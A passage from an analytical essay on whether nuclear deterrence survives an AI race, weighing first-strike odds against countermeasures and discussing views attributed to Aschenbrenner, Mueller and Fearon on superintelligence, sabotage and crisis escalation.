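If a country has 200 weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 percent, which leaves almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. The target country could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep submarines in inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

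Aschenbrenner disagrees because he thinks superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons. Fearon has the better argument as long as the target has time to respond. But new submarines and command systems also take time to fund and build, so a country with slow institutions would have more to fear from a fast takeoff.

Nuclear deterrence offers less protection against small attacks. Mueller lists sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations among the ways to slow a rival's AI, and an attacker may hope that nobody can prove who was responsible. Such attacks are more likely than a surprise missile strike, although one could still lead to a larger war.

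Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about two countries that fear each other's next move during an intense crisis or the opening days of a war. That is also when governments are most willing to waive reviews and release emergency money. Each side would have good reason to expect the other's institutional delays to shrink, so those delays would reassure it least at these times.
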